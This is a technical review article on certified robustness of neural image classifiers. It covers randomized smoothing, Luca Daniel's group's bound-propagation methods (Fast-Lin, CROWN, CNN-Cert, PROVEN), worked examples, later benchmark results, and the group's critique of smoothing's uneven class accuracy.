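# Luca Daniel's group on bound propagation and randomized smoothing

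## Two ways to prove that a classifier resists small changes to its input

Research on certified robustness seeks mathematical proof that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. Luca Daniel, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, and his group began working on the subject in 2018 with co-authors at IBM and elsewhere. Their first methods used bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a given neural network's output, layer by layer. In 2019 a competing technique, randomized smoothing, gave strong results on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes that was out of reach for bound propagation. The group then published a critique of smoothing and a stronger certificate for it.

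### Certificates, balls and radii

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a network that classified the original correctly gets the altered version wrong. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. When one attack fails, a different one may still succeed. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's answer at one input stays the same under every perturbation in a stated set.

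That set is usually an ℓp ball, which contains all perturbations whose size in the ℓp norm is at most a given radius. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. For an image of two pixels, the three balls are a diamond, a disc and a square. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows one value to change from 0 to 1, or 100 values to change by 0.1 each.

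An input's minimum distortion is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum distortion, and a certificate gives a lower bound, called the certified radius. The usual score for a whole method is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least a given size.

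Computing the minimum distortion exactly would show how large a change a classifier can resist, but this is infeasible for large networks. Most of the networks in question use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any one pattern of units being on or off, the network is a linear function that is easy to search, but N units can have up to 2^N such patterns. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), lists the problem as NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even guarantee a certified radius that is always at least some fixed fraction of the true one. In 2019 exact methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 activations, and only with special training that made the networks less expressive.

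Bound propagation starts from a ball around the input, computes upper and lower bounds on every unit in the first layer, uses those to bound the second layer, and continues to the output scores. If the bounds prove that the predicted class's score stays above all the others, the prediction is certified within that ball for the original, unmodified network. The certified radius may be smaller than the largest radius within which the prediction actually stays the same.

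Randomized smoothing does not analyze the inside of the network. It uses the original classifier, called the base classifier, to build a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when random noise is added to the input. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who wants the guarantee must deploy that one.

### The smoothing theorem

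Lecuyer and colleagues had already used this construction to obtain the first certified classifier for ImageNet, and another group had improved the radius. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the available information allows. Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Suppose the base classifier returns its top class on noisy copies of the input with probability at least pA, and every other class with probability at most pB. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer under every perturbation with ℓ2 norm below

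R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. If σ = 0.5 and pA is at least 0.9, then pB is at most 0.1. These bounds give terms of about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. When an attacker shifts the input by a vector δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ too. The only known fact about the base classifier is that a share pA of the original cloud falls in the top class's decision region, the set of inputs it assigns to that class. The proof therefore considers all regions that contain this share of the original cloud and finds the worst case, the one that contains the least of the shifted cloud.

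By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, the worst region leaves out exactly those points where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the worst base classifier is linear. Its boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the input. After the shift, the top class keeps a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the cloud, which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more than two classes, the same reasoning also limits how much the runner-up can gain, which gives the general formula.

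Cohen and colleagues call this radius tight because no larger ball can be proved from pA and pB alone. For every perturbation beyond R, some base classifier is consistent with pA and pB but yields a smoothed classifier that changes its answer. For a particular network, the radius can still fall far short of the minimum distortion. In their example, which has one input variable and σ = 1, the base classifier returns class B between −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. Less than half of the noise falls in that interval wherever the input lies, so the smoothed classifier always answers A and its minimum distortion is infinite. At the input 0, however, pA is only about 0.54, and the theorem certifies a radius of 0.1. More information about the base classifier could close such a gap.

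### Sampling, abstention and the cap on the radius

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It first runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class. It then runs the classifier on 100,000 fresh copies, counts how often that class comes up, and converts the count into a lower confidence bound on pA. For pB it uses one minus that bound, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. The failure probability α, the chance over the random draws that a certificate is wrong, was 0.001 in the experiments.

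In the middle of the range, sampling reduces the radius only slightly. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA is about 0.897, and using it instead of 0.9 reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.63 at σ = 0.5. The main drawback is time, since sampling took 110 seconds per ImageNet image on the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that, at that rate, the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take over 1,500 GPU-hours.

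Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain often, even inside the certified radius, by moving an image to a point where the top two classes nearly tie.

The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified, however robust the classifier is. If all n copies agree, the best lower bound on pA is α^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for α = 0.001 and n = 100,000. The largest possible radius is then 3.8σ. More samples raise this limit only slowly, since a radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies and 5σ takes about 24 million. In practice a larger radius needs more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

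The ImageNet results show both effects. Cohen and colleagues trained standard 50-layer networks as the base classifiers, using noisy copies of the training images (noise augmentation). The entries are certified accuracy on 500 test images, in percent.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
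| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros come from the cap, which lies at about 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and at 1.9 for σ = 0.50. (The paper's opening summary credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50. That must be a slip, since the cap rules it out.)

### ImageNet since 2019

The largest later improvement on the main 2019 result, 49% at radius 0.5, came from removing noise from the image before classifying it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, reached 71% by putting an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The two models together count as one base classifier, and the theorem still applies because it assumes nothing about the base classifier.

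The highest figure from 2025 or 2026 at this radius appears to be 74%, with 64% at radius 1.0. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, obtained it by training the classifier on the images that the diffusion model cleans up worst. But they certified only 100 images, with 10,000 noisy copies each. With so few images, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 82%, so the lead over the 71% from 2022 may be chance. The comparison within their own experiment is somewhat more informative. The earlier method scored 68% there, after fine-tuning and with a classifier of the same size.

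The results in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) are more reliable, because they come from 500 images with 100,000 copies of each. Lei, Berner and colleagues merged noise removal and classification into one network and certified 64.0% of the images at radius 0.5 and 51.2% at radius 1.0, taking 1 minute 41 seconds per image. By any of these figures, smoothing certifies far more of ImageNet than it did in 2019.

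The conflict over the noise level has been harder to remove. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used a second smoothed model to set the noise level σ for each image, and proved that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. This beat a fixed σ at several radii on CIFAR-10's small images. On ImageNet, their best version gave a single classifier that did passably at both small and large radii, certifying 60.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 did better at the smaller radius, with 64.4%, and a fixed σ of 1.0 did better at the larger, with 24.0%.

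In 2019 Cohen and colleagues contrasted their result with methods that analyse a network around one particular input. They wrote that none of these methods had been shown to be feasible on networks large enough for ImageNet, and that all of them either assumed a specific architecture or needed extensive customization for new ones. Their list included Fast-Lin and CROWN, two bound propagation methods that Daniel co-authored.

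The criticism that bound propagation scales poorly still largely holds, and Park and colleagues repeat it in 2026. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which checks its networks with a descendant of CROWN, tests nothing larger than TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Smoothing is no longer the only method that works on the full ImageNet, though. A different deterministic approach builds networks whose output provably cannot change faster than a set rate as the input changes, and calculates the certified radius from that rate. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) quote 35.0% certified accuracy for such a network at ℓ2 radius 0.14, from a single run of the network per image. Smoothing reached 56.08% in their test but needed 2,000 runs. The architectures differ, so the gap is only a rough guide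 to how much accuracy is lost by using the single-run certificate.

### Deterministic, probable and "exact"

A deterministic certificate involves no chance, whereas a smoothing certificate can be wrong with probability up to α, which no number of samples can reduce to zero. Certifying 50,000 images at α = 0.001 could therefore produce as many as 50 false certificates on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which extends the deterministic rate-of-change approach to networks with a billion parameters, argues that this error rate is too high for security-critical uses and that a smaller α would need significantly more samples. The claim about samples looks overstated. By the formula for the cap, reducing α from 0.001 to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same maximum radius, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly depends on α.

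Some recent work weakens the guarantee further to save time. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the outcome of the sampling, and Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the certificate with a fast test tuned on a set of sample inputs. Both cut the certification step to a single run of a network. The α of ordinary smoothing holds for each input separately, but these methods control only the average error rate over future inputs, which gives less assurance to a user with an unusual image.

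Deterministic certificates are often called "exact", which can mislead. Cohen and colleagues reserve the word for methods that correctly decide whether a harmful perturbation exists within a given radius, while Sun and colleagues use "exact guarantees" for deterministic methods in general. A certificate from Fast-Lin or CROWN is exact only in the second, weaker sense. Its proof doesn't rely on chance, but the certified radius may be well below the minimum distortion.

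Even the weaker sense needs a caveat, because these proofs usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, while computers use floating-point arithmetic and round after nearly every step. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A network's output scores are long sums, so they shift slightly with the order in which the processor adds the terms. If a proof shows the right class ahead by a very small margin, the running program may still put another class first. The program that computes the bounds also rounds, and can report a lower bound slightly above the true one. Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up removes the error in the bounds. Allowing for rounding inside the deployed network requires an extra safety margin or a proof about its actual arithmetic.

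Computer arithmetic can undermine randomized smoothing's guarantee in a different way. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds, but it assumes that exact Gaussian noise is added to the input without error. A computer can only approximate this.

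## Bounds computed layer by layer: Fast-Lin, CROWN, CNN-Cert and PROVEN

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, assumes at each layer that all units can take their worst values at once. The resulting bounds are valid but wider than necessary, because two units that depend on the same pixels often cannot reach their worst values together, and the excess grows from layer to layer. Daniel's group reduced this excess by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced the first of these methods, Fast-Lin, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*.

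### Fast-Lin

Fast-Lin works with the margin g, the score of the predicted class minus the score of one rival class. A certificate requires g to stay positive throughout the ball for every rival.

Each neuron receives a weighted sum y and outputs ReLU(y). Given guaranteed limits l and u on y, the neuron is in one of three states:

- If l ≥ 0, it is always on and outputs y.
- If u ≤ 0, it is always off and outputs 0.
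- If l < 0 < u, its state is uncertain.

Only uncertain neurons need an approximation. Fast-Lin encloses them between two parallel lines:

u/(u−l) · y ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u/(u−l) · (y − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin.

The method then works backward from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. For a lower bound on g, it replaces an output by its lower line where the weight is positive and by its upper line where the weight is negative. This leaves a linear function of that layer's inputs, which are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The substitution repeats until only the pixels remain:

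g(x) ≥ A·x + d.

The minimum of the right-hand side over an ℓp ball of radius ε around the image x0 is A·x0 + d − ε‖A‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so no optimization solver is needed. For an ℓ∞ ball, ‖A‖q is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, because the worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the right-hand side.

Fast-Lin computes the limits l and u with the same procedure. It gets the first layer's limits directly from the ball, then works up the network, treating each neuron in a later layer as if it were the output. If the final bound on g is positive, Fast-Lin tries a larger radius, and otherwise a smaller one. It continues this bisection until it finds the largest certifiable radius to the desired precision.

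Using parallel lines saves time because the upper and lower bounds share one set of coefficients. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter had derived the same layer bounds by relaxing the verification problem to a linear program and working with its dual, where every feasible solution gives a valid bound. One choice of dual variables produces exactly Fast-Lin's formulas.

### A network small enough to check by hand

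Consider the margin

g = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) + 2

at the input (1, 0), with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.75. Then x1 lies between 0.25 and 1.75, x2 lies between −0.75 and 0.75, and both neurons receive something between −0.5 and 2.5. Interval arithmetic combines the lowest output of the sum neuron, 0, with the highest output of the difference neuron, 2.5. Its bound is 0 − 2.5 + 2 = −0.5, which proves nothing.

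Both neurons are uncertain, so Fast-Lin uses lines of slope 2.5/3 = 5/6. The sum neuron has a positive weight and gets the lower line. The difference neuron has a negative weight and gets the upper one:

g ≥ (5/6)(x1 + x2) − (5/6)(x1 − x2 + 0.5) + 2 = (5/3)x2 + 19/12.

The x1 terms cancel, but interval arithmetic cannot account for this dependence. The bound is 0.33 at x2 = −0.75, so the certificate holds. The true minimum of g is 0.5, reached for example at (1, −0.75).

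Bisection gives the certified radii in the last column. The row for CROWN, the group's next method, anticipates the calculation below.

| Method | Lower bound on g at radius 0.75 | Largest radius certified |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| CROWN | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Exact | 0.50 | 1.00 |

### How tight Fast-Lin was in practice

Weng and colleagues could compare Fast-Lin with exact answers only on toy networks. On a network with two layers of 20 neurons, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, Fast-Lin certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. Reluplex, an exact solver, found a minimum distortion of 0.078 but took more than 10,000 times as long. Solving a linear program for every neuron increased the certified radius only to 0.032.

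These averages cover 100 test images, each with one randomly chosen rival class. A radius certified against all rival classes would be smaller. For one larger MNIST network, the average radius was 0.022 against a random rival and 0.018 against the runner-up class.

Exact solvers could not handle the larger networks, so the only comparison there is with attacks. For two layers of 1,024 neurons on MNIST, the certified radius was 0.031, and the attacks needed a perturbation of 0.129, about four times larger. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 0.0013 and 0.022, a factor of 16. Fast-Lin took about 11 seconds per image on one CPU core for that network, which was fast for 2018, but a radius of 0.0013 has little practical value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighboring brightness levels in an 8-bit image differ by 0.0039, so an ℓ∞ ball of that radius around the image contains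 no other 8-bit image.

The weakness came partly from the networks rather than the method. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, raised the certified radius of a three-layer MNIST network from 0.022 to 0.173. The problem is also hard to approximate. For the ℓ1 norm, Weng and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer even to within a factor of about ln n for a network with n neurons, again unless P = NP.

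### CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which doesn't require the upper and lower lines to be parallel. CROWN keeps Fast-Lin's upper line, but its lower line can be ay for any slope a between 0 and 1. It uses a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. This minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is (a·l² + (1−a)·u²)/2 and so is always smallest at a = 0 or a = 1.

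Suppose an uncertain neuron's input lies between −2 and 1. Fast-Lin's lower line has a slope of 1/3, so it falls to −0.67 at an input of −2, although a ReLU never outputs less than 0. CROWN's lower line stays at 0, which reduces the area between the line and the ReLU from 1 to 0.5.

A smaller area does not guarantee a better certificate. In the two-neuron example, CROWN's rule gives the sum neuron the lower line y. The area falls from 0.63 to 0.13, yet

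g ≥ (x1 + x2) − (5/6)(x1 − x2 + 0.5) + 2 = x1/6 + (11/6)x2 + 19/12,

whose minimum is 0.25, below Fast-Lin's 0.33. The area gives equal weight to all values of y, but the certificate depends on the single input where the linear bound is lowest. That input is (0.25, −0.75), where the sum neuron receives −0.5 and CROWN's line lies below Fast-Lin's. Since both bounds are valid, a user can compute both and keep the better one.

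On the larger networks, CROWN's rule usually gave larger radii than Fast-Lin's. Zhang and colleagues reused the 100 images and random rival classes, and CROWN's average radii were 19–21% larger on a four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 gain was still small in absolute terms, from 0.0013 to 0.0017. CROWN took roughly twice as long to compute.

The more lasting contribution was that the backward substitution works for any activation function that has a line above and a line below it. The hyperbolic tangent, sigmoid and arctangent are S-shaped, curving upward to the left of zero and downward to the right. If the whole input range is to the right of zero, a tangent gives the upper line and the chord between the endpoints gives the lower one. If it is to the left, the chord gives the upper line and a tangent gives the lower one. If the range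 includes zero, the upper line starts at the left endpoint and touches the curve at a point on the right, found by binary search. The lower line is the mirror image. These functions added about 20% to the computing time.

### CNN-Cert

Fast-Lin and CROWN handled only fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply one small filter at every position. A convolution can be rewritten as a fully connected layer, but the resulting matrix is huge and nearly all zeros. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) avoided these matrices by keeping the linear bounds themselves in the form of convolutions, so each step of the backward substitution combines two filters instead of multiplying two matrices.

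Other building blocks needed bounds of their own:

- **Max-pooling** outputs the largest of several values, so it needs a linear function above the maximum and another below it. For two values between 0 and 1, CNN-Cert's formulas give their average as the lower bound and their average plus 0.5 as the upper bound.
- **Residual blocks** add their input to their output. The input is already linear, so its contribution to the bound is exact.
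- **Batch normalization** only scales and shifts its input once training is over, which also requires no approximation.

With the same bounding lines, CNN-Cert certifies the same radii as CROWN in less time. On small convolutional networks it was 3 to 11 times as fast as the original Fast-Lin, but only 1.4 to 5 times as fast as a version of Fast-Lin that skips the zeros in the weight matrices. For a purely convolutional network, CNN-Cert's running time grows with the square of the image's width, compared with the sixth power for the fully connected equivalent. But it grows with the sixth power of the number of layers instead of the square, because the combined filter widens with each step back through the layers.

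CNN-Cert was far from practical use in its largest test, on a seven-layer network for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. It took about an hour and a half (5,300 to 5,500 seconds) per image and certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.0016, which is smaller than a change of one brightness level in a single pixel value. The group's earlier method, CLEVER, which gives an estimate without a guarantee, put the minimum distortion at 0.43. Most of the paper's averages, including the 0.0016 radius, come from only ten images.

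At the end of the Fast-Lin paper, Weng and colleagues said they hoped to evaluate large networks such as ResNets on ImageNet. CNN-Cert added support for the network components that Fast-Lin lacked, but the residual networks that Boopathy and colleagues tested had two to four residual blocks and classified MNIST digits.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines can close only part of the gap. Fast-Lin and CROWN treat each uncertain neuron separately and enclose its graph in a convex region. The smallest such region is the triangle below the upper line and above both 0 and y. A single lower line can follow only one of the triangle's two lower sides, whereas a linear program can use both.

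Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked how much the best possible use of the triangle relaxation would gain. They unified existing methods of this type in one framework and spent more than 22 CPU-years computing its optimal solution for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR. The optimum hardly narrowed the gap between the certified radii and the distortions that attacks needed to succeed. Daniel was not a co-author, but two of the co-authors, Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh, had worked on Fast-Lin and CROWN.

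The same barrier applies to the two-neuron example. With the full triangle for each neuron, the lowest possible value of g is 0.33. Fast-Lin already proves this bound, so no choice of lines can prove a tighter one, even though the true minimum is 0.5.

Daniel did co-author the group's next attempt to improve the lines, and is listed last. *Fastened CROWN* (Lyu, Ko and colleagues, 2019) replaced CROWN's fixed rule with an optimization that looks for tighter bounds. In the example, a lower line of slope a for the sum neuron gives a bound of a − 0.5 up to a = 5/6 and 0.75 − 0.5a beyond it. The bound is highest at a = 5/6, so an optimizer would improve CROWN's 0.25 to 0.33.

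One way past the barrier is to use more information about each neuron. The triangle for the difference neuron uses only the range of x1 − x2 and ignores the separate limits on x1 and x2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives tighter bounds for single neurons that take such limits into account. Here one of them is

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 − (2/3)x2 + 0.25.

It holds at the four corners of the square of allowed inputs, and therefore everywhere inside, because the ReLU is convex. Together with CROWN's lower line for the sum neuron, it gives g ≥ (5/3)x2 + 1.75, whose minimum is exactly 0.5.

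The other way is to split the problem into cases. If x1 − x2 is negative, the difference neuron outputs 0 and CROWN's line gives g ≥ 1.5. If x1 − x2 is positive, the neuron outputs x1 − x2 and g is at least 2x2 + 2, which is again at least 0.5. One split makes the bound exact here, but in a large network the number of cases can double with every split, so a verifier has to choose its splits carefully and stop as soon as a case is settled.

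### How far the method scales in 2026

Splitting is central to α,β-CROWN, the most successful descendant of CROWN. Huan Zhang and a student, Xiangru Zhong, lead its team at the University of Illinois; Daniel is not a member. The α part adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, and the β part builds the conditions of each split into the bounds. This α is unrelated to the failure probability α in smoothing. The program runs on graphics cards, so it can process many cases at once.

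According to Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, the tool won the annual verification competition every year from 2021 to 2025. In 2025 it beat six other ranked tools, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in 2026, against twelve others, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 2026 image benchmarks included these:

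| Network | Images | Parameters | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |
| ResNet | Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Two small vision transformers | CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds |

Bound propagation is much faster than when CNN-Cert needed an hour and a half for a seven-layer network, although much of the speed comes from graphics cards. But the sizes in the table overstate what it can do routinely. There are only 18 VGG-16 problems, far too few to estimate certified accuracy, and they range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of clean images correctly. The Tiny ImageNet problems are hard in one respect, since the α,β-CROWN team left out images that plain CROWN could verify. A tool can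 also finish first without solving every problem, because a timeout scores zero, while a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

The competition's 2026 benchmarks contain no ResNet for the full ImageNet, so they still do not cover Fast-Lin's original target. Randomized smoothing had already certified such networks on 500 images in 2019.

The original technique remains useful as a component. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that combines an attack with CROWN and α-CROWN, came ninth of 13. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second. It also optimizes slopes as α-CROWN does.

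Rounding has also caused problems in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both would be counted as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it meets the original conditions exactly.

### PROVEN: random noise instead of an adversary

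In December 2018 the group applied its linear bounds to a different question, how likely random noise is to change the answer. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same inequality, g(x) ≥ A·x + d. If the noise always stays inside the ball, the probability that g(x) is positive is at least the probability that A·x + d is positive. The second probability is much easier to bound because A·x is a weighted sum of random pixel values.

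Suppose that the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε. Let μ = A·x0 + d be the value of the linear bound at the original image. As long as μ is positive, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such sums stray from their mean, shows that the answer beats the rival class with probability at least

1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²)).

A 99.99% probabilistic certificate requires μ to be at least 4.3·ε‖A‖₂, while a worst-case certificate for the same ball requires μ to exceed ε‖A‖₁. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST image had coefficients of equal size, ‖A‖₁ would be 28 times ‖A‖₂, and for a fixed A and d the noise could be 6.5 times as large as in the worst case. This is because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, while an attacker can choose changes whose effects all add up. The actual gain is much smaller because A and d depend on ε.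 In a larger ball, more neurons become uncertain, which weakens the linear bound.

At 99.99%, the certified noise size was up to 78.9% larger than the worst-case radius on small networks. The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 32.8% for large networks, but that figure is for a network with arctangent units, and its tables show a gain of 76.1% for a large two-layer ReLU network on MNIST. With CROWN's lines, the gain dropped to 47.1% for three layers, 33.9% for four, and 10.6% for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. These are averages over ten images, though repeated draws of ten gave similar gains.

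The results for Gaussian noise are less secure. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so Weng and colleagues limit its standard deviation to a third of the radius and argue that 99.7% of it then falls inside the ball. That percentage is correct for one pixel, but with 784 independent pixels at this limit, all of them stay inside an ℓ∞ ball only about 12% of the time. The linear bound need not hold outside the ball, so the 99.99% does not follow.

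Even where the mathematics is sound, PROVEN's probability is over random perturbations, so its guarantee does not cover an attacker who chooses the perturbation. Up to one noise pattern in 10,000 may change the answer, and an attacker can pick one of those. The abstract's description of a prediction that "cannot be altered under any constrained ℓp norm perturbation" therefore suggests more protection than PROVEN gives. PROVEN is suited to accidental noise, such as sensor errors, if the distribution of that noise is known. In randomized smoothing, the failure probability α concerns only the sampling, and a valid certificate also covers perturbations that an attacker chooses.

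## The group's critique: smoothing shrinks some classes more than others

In March 2020 Daniel's group published *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021), a critique of the rival technique. They concede that certificates based on linear or convex relaxation "can hardly scale to state-of-the-art DNNs on ImageNet", citing methods that include the group's own Fast-Lin and CROWN, and that smoothing can certify such networks. But they argue that smoothing makes a classifier far less accurate on some classes than on others, and that the gap widens with the noise level σ, which has to be high for large certified radii.

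### Why a decision region shrinks

Suppose a class's decision region is a ball of radius R in d dimensions. With two classes, the smoothed classifier assigns an image to this class only if more than half of its noisy copies fall inside the ball. For an image on the ball's surface, more than half of the copies fall outside, because the ball curves away from its tangent plane. The smoothed region is therefore smaller than the original at any noise level.

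With enough noise the region disappears altogether. The center of the ball keeps more copies inside than any other point, so once the class loses the center, it has lost everything. To win among c classes, a class needs at least a share 1/c of the copies. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the center falls short of this share once σ exceeds

R√(c/d).

Any bounded region fits inside some ball, so the same limit applies to it.

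With R = 1 and two classes, the theorem's limit on σ is 0.82 in three dimensions and 0.20 in 50. By the group's numerical calculation, the ball-shaped region vanishes earlier, at 0.651 and 0.141. The limit is much looser when there are many classes. In high dimensions, nearly all noise vectors have a length close to σ√d, so the share inside the ball drops from almost all to almost none near σ = R/√d, whatever the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values and ten classes, a ball of radius 10 vanishes at σ = 0.18, while the theorem's limit is 0.57.

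Regions that extend to infinity can shrink too. In a two-class problem in the plane, one class might occupy the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. At the point (t, t), each coordinate of a noisy copy stays positive with probability Φ(t/σ), so the copy lands in the quadrant with probability Φ(t/σ)². This exceeds one half only if t is above 0.545σ, so smoothing moves the boundary inward by 0.77σ along the diagonal.

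Mohapatra and colleagues prove the same for cones in any number of dimensions. The tip moves inward by a distance proportional to σ, but the region never vanishes, because nearly all noisy copies of a point far enough inside the cone also fall inside it. With two classes, every cone narrower than a half-space shrinks. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, their proof covers cones whose sides make an angle of up to 83.2° with the axis, where 90° would be a half-space. A flat boundary doesn't move, and at a curved boundary the neighboring classes gain whatever one class loses.

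### Class accuracies on CIFAR-10

Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise augmentation and smoothed them at the same noise level. Misclassified images count as zero in the mean radius over all images.

| Noise level σ | Worst class (%) | Best class (%) | Mean radius, correct images | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
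| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | 9.8 | 61.2 | 1.25 | 0.44 |
| 2.00 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 1.80 | 0.32 |

As σ rises from 0.12 to 1.00, the accuracy gap between the best and worst classes doubles, from 26 to 52 percentage points. Cats are the worst class at both values. Above 1.00 the gap narrows, but only because the best class also loses accuracy.

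Neither mean radius shows this. The mean for correctly classified images keeps rising because it leaves out the growing number of errors. The mean over all images includes them, but it stays almost the same from σ = 0.50 to 1.00 while the worst class loses half its accuracy. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large mean radius, and that the measure responds mostly to improvements on easy images.

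Smoothing a network trained without noise augmentation sharply lowers its accuracy on most classes. One such CIFAR-10 network classified between 78% and 96% of each class correctly before smoothing. After smoothing at σ = 0.25, its accuracy was 0% on more than three quarters of the classes and 72% on the best one. On ImageNet, the same noise level reduced accuracy on the median class from 78% to 10%. These networks were not trained on noisy images and assigned most of them to a few classes. The results show why augmentation is necessary, but they are a poor guide to how classifiers used in practice would behave.

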